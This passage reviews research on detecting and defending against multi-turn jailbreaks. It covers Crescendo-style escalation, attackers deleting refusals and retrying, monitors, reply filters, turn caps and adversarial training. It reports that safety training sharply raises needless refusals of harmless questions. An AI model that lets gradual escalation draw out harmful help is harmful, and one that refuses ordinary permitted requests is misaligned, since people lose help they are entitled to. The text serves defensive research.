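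False alarms are a particular problem for a detector that checks every turn, because each turn is another chance to be wrong. A detector that flags 2% of harmless messages will flag about 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations if its errors are independent (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler ran a much larger test. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* describes a detector that condenses each turn and then looks for patterns across the condensed turns, which takes less computation than processing a long conversation as one text. On 14,038 conversations, the detector reached an F1 of 93.9%, 7 points above Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems tested, with half the false-alarm rate.

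### Predicting an attack from its path

Both of those detectors look for signs of harm in the text. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tried to predict a successful attack before any harmful reply appears. They turned each message into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, so that a conversation becomes a path. They measured the path's shape, for instance its total length and how directly it leads away from the start. Using 7,525 Crescendo attacks of up to eight turns on four models, they trained simple classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones.

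The classifiers at first reached an AUROC of 0.99, but they relied mostly on the number of turns. A Crescendo attack stops when it succeeds, after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed one runs to the limit. When Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Perez and colleagues' classifier had relied on a similar shortcut, marking messages as offensive partly because of their position in the conversation.

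On these shortened conversations, the classifiers caught 66% to 69% of the successful attacks, but only 29% to 32% of their alarms were correct. Since 21.9% of the attacks succeeded, the classifiers must have wrongly flagged 40% to 46% of the failed ones. These rates are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform in ordinary use, because Ozmen and Majumdar compared attacks only with other attacks. A monitor for a public chatbot has to tell attacks from harmless conversations, which may be easier or harder.

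The signal appeared early. The AUROC was still 0.61 with only the first two turns. Llama Guard 4, Meta's content filter, was at chance (0.49) on the first four. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since Llama Guard is meant to recognise harmful content and those turns may not have contained any.

### Filtering the replies

Xu and colleagues also used their classifiers as filters, in what they called a two-stage model. The classifiers check the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either looks unsafe, the chatbot sends a prepared apology or changes the subject, as in the baked-in versions. The prepared answer then becomes part of the dialogue history, so the chatbot's next reply doesn't build on an offensive one.

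On the 180 hostile histories, a filter trained without the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data cut BlenderBot's unsafe replies from 45.0% to 12.8%. The filter trained on that data cut them to 5.6%, or about ten replies compared with 81 unfiltered. A second classifier, which steered the chatbot away from subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, reduced them to 3.4%.

The filter did little harm to ordinary conversations. In these, the version trained on attacks changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, though adding the topic classifier raised this to 4.8%. When people chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time, 47% picked the filtered BlenderBot over the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance. The safety result probably overstates the filter's performance slightly, because the test histories came from the same crowdworker project as the training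 data.

Chen and colleagues tested a ready-made filter from ParlAI, the software platform behind BlenderBot, against their own attack. The table shows the toxic sentence generation rate for the attacker trained on sentences in order of increasing toxicity.

| Target | Without a filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 90 million parameters | 60% | 10% |
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | 33% | 2% |
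| DialoGPT, 762 million parameters | 41% | 9% |

These figures are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues removed the replies that the filter flagged, then used the Perspective API to count the conversations that still had a toxic reply. The figures therefore count only cases where Perspective and the filter disagreed. Xu and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that a filtered chatbot looks perfect if the filter and the judge are the same classifier, and that if they differ, the result depends largely on how similar they are. They recommended using only human judges for filtered chatbots.

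In their introduction, Chen and colleagues give different figures for the filter (5.1%, 2.3% and 2.5%) and call them non-toxic-to-toxic rates. In their results, they present these figures as toxic sentence generation rates, averaged over four versions of the attacker.

The other defence they tried was knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Earlier work with single messages had suggested that distilled chatbots were less toxic. Under the same attack, the undistilled model gave a toxic reply in 33% of conversations, the distilled BlenderBot with 400 million parameters in 5%, and the distilled version with 90 million in 60%. Distillation is therefore not a reliable defence, and there is little reason to expect it to be, since a model that imitates another can pick up its faults.

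### Filters for jailbreaks

Filtering still makes sense for refusal-trained assistants, but checking one reply at a time is a weaker defence for them than it was for BlenderBot. This is because an insult is usually visible in the reply that contains it, while a reply in a Crescendo conversation may look like an ordinary explanation until one sees what the user has been working towards.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, describe a filter that holds each reply in a buffer and checks it against the conversation before the user can see it. The filter first records facts about each turn, such as whether the user has stated a harmful objective or the reply contains procedural detail. It then compares these facts with ten forbidden patterns written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. A pattern such as

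F(p ∧ X q)

means that at some turn (F) fact p holds and at the next turn (X) fact q holds. If p were "the user asks for the next step towards a harmful goal" and q "the reply gives usable instructions", the pattern would match a conversation in which the second directly followed the first.

Every pattern requires evidence that the assistant helped, so a harmful request followed by a refusal isn't flagged. The two-stage BlenderBot needed a stricter rule that changed the subject whenever the user's message looked unsafe, because the chatbot couldn't be trusted to answer such a message well. A filter for an assistant trained to refuse can leave some unsafe messages for the assistant to handle. The researchers report that the method detected attacks better than several open-source filters while keeping false alarms under control.

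*D-Judge* (2026) targets the judge model whose estimates guide the attacker's next message, a component the early attacks lacked. The defence rewrites the assistant's replies to mislead the judge while preserving their meaning. This took an average of 1.5 rewrites in a normal conversation and 2.5 in an attack, which adds cost and delay. The defence is unlikely to work against messages already refined on another model, as SEMA's are. It would also have had no effect on Chen et al.'s attack, which used no feedback.

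### Ending the conversation

Perez and colleagues' advice to stop offensive dialogues early made sense for Gopher, where one offensive reply was a sign that more were likely. It is much less useful against a jailbreak, where the first harmful reply may be all the attacker wanted. To prevent that reply, a service would have to act on earlier signs, such as repeated refusals or an alert from a monitor like Ozmen and Majumdar's, and accept more false alarms.

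A simpler option is to limit the length of every conversation. In February 2023, Microsoft capped its new Bing chatbot at five turns per session after finding that very long sessions could confuse the model. A cap would probably have helped the early chatbots, since crowdworkers were more successful later in a conversation and each turn gave them another try.

A five-turn cap would have stopped few of the successful Crescendo attacks that Ozmen and Majumdar ran. About 5,240 attacks succeeded, and only about 640 of those lasted six turns or more, so nearly nine in ten would have fitted within the cap. These counts leave out exchanges that the attacker deleted after a refusal, up to two per attack, so a cap that included them would have stopped a few more. A cap on turns also has no effect on attacks that put a whole conversation into one message.

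Some assistants can now end a conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave this ability to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its chat apps, for extreme cases where a user keeps making harmful or abusive requests after the model tries to redirect them. The company described it mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare, not as a defence against jailbreaks. The user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so it is a small obstacle to an attacker who already deletes refusals and tries again. But the service still has a record of the deleted messages, and a monitor could use them as evidence even though they are no longer in the assistant's context.

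### Training on collected attacks

Early researchers mostly used the attacks they collected to train classifiers. With baked-in safety, Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot itself, but on ordinary conversations that a classifier had flagged. Perez and colleagues proposed training the chatbot on the attacks that had worked, for example by lowering the probability of the offensive replies it had given. They also suggested training the attacker and the chatbot together, so that each would adapt to the other.

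The argument for training on adversarial conversations still holds. BlenderBot's training data contained few good answers to insults, and an assistant's refusal training may contain few harmful requests that follow a series of harmless turns. Adding such conversations should fill that gap.

*ShallowDefend* compares several ways of doing so on the same data. Half of the training conversations come from five kinds of multi-turn attack, including Crescendo and SEMA. The other half are harmless conversations of similar form and length, so that the model can't use length as a shortcut. The paper's own method makes the model state a decision to comply or refuse before it replies. In one version, the reward is

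R = 1 if the last decision is correct and a reply follows it, otherwise 0

The correct decision is known in advance, because the researchers built each conversation from a request they had already labelled harmful or harmless. A reply must follow the decision, because otherwise a model could earn rewards by deciding to refuse and then writing nothing. Only the last turn counts, because the earlier turns of an attack are mostly harmless and the model would earn rewards for easy decisions.

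The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The "human attacks" are conversations from Scale AI's study. The last two columns show how often the model refused harmless questions in two standard tests, XSTest and XSB.

| Training | Safe replies, average of five tests | Safe replies to human attacks | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
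| Pairs of safe and unsafe replies | 69.4% | 46.7% | 10.4% | 34.4% |
| Examples of safe replies | 75.9% | 55.1% | 14.0% | 45.6% |
| Stated decision, rule-based reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Stated decision, reward from a judge model | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |

The safer models generally refused more harmless questions. The paper calls the loss of helpfulness modest, but needless refusals on XSTest doubled with the rule-based reward. The same method raised them on XSB from 15.6% to 56.8% for a second model, Qwen3-8B. Both tests contain questions chosen to trigger refusals, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. *TRACE* (2026) describes the same trade-off as a common result of safety training.

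BlenderBot could change the subject with almost no harm to users, since nobody was relying on it for an answer. When an assistant refuses needlessly, someone doesn't get the help they came for, so developers have a stronger reason to limit this kind of training.

The training also worked best against attacks similar to those in the data. With the rule-based reward, Llama replied safely to about 99% of the attacks built from two standard sets of harmful requests, but to only 58.5% of the human attacks. Xu and colleagues' classifiers had the same weakness in 2020. Those trained without attacks on chatbots did poorly on such attacks.
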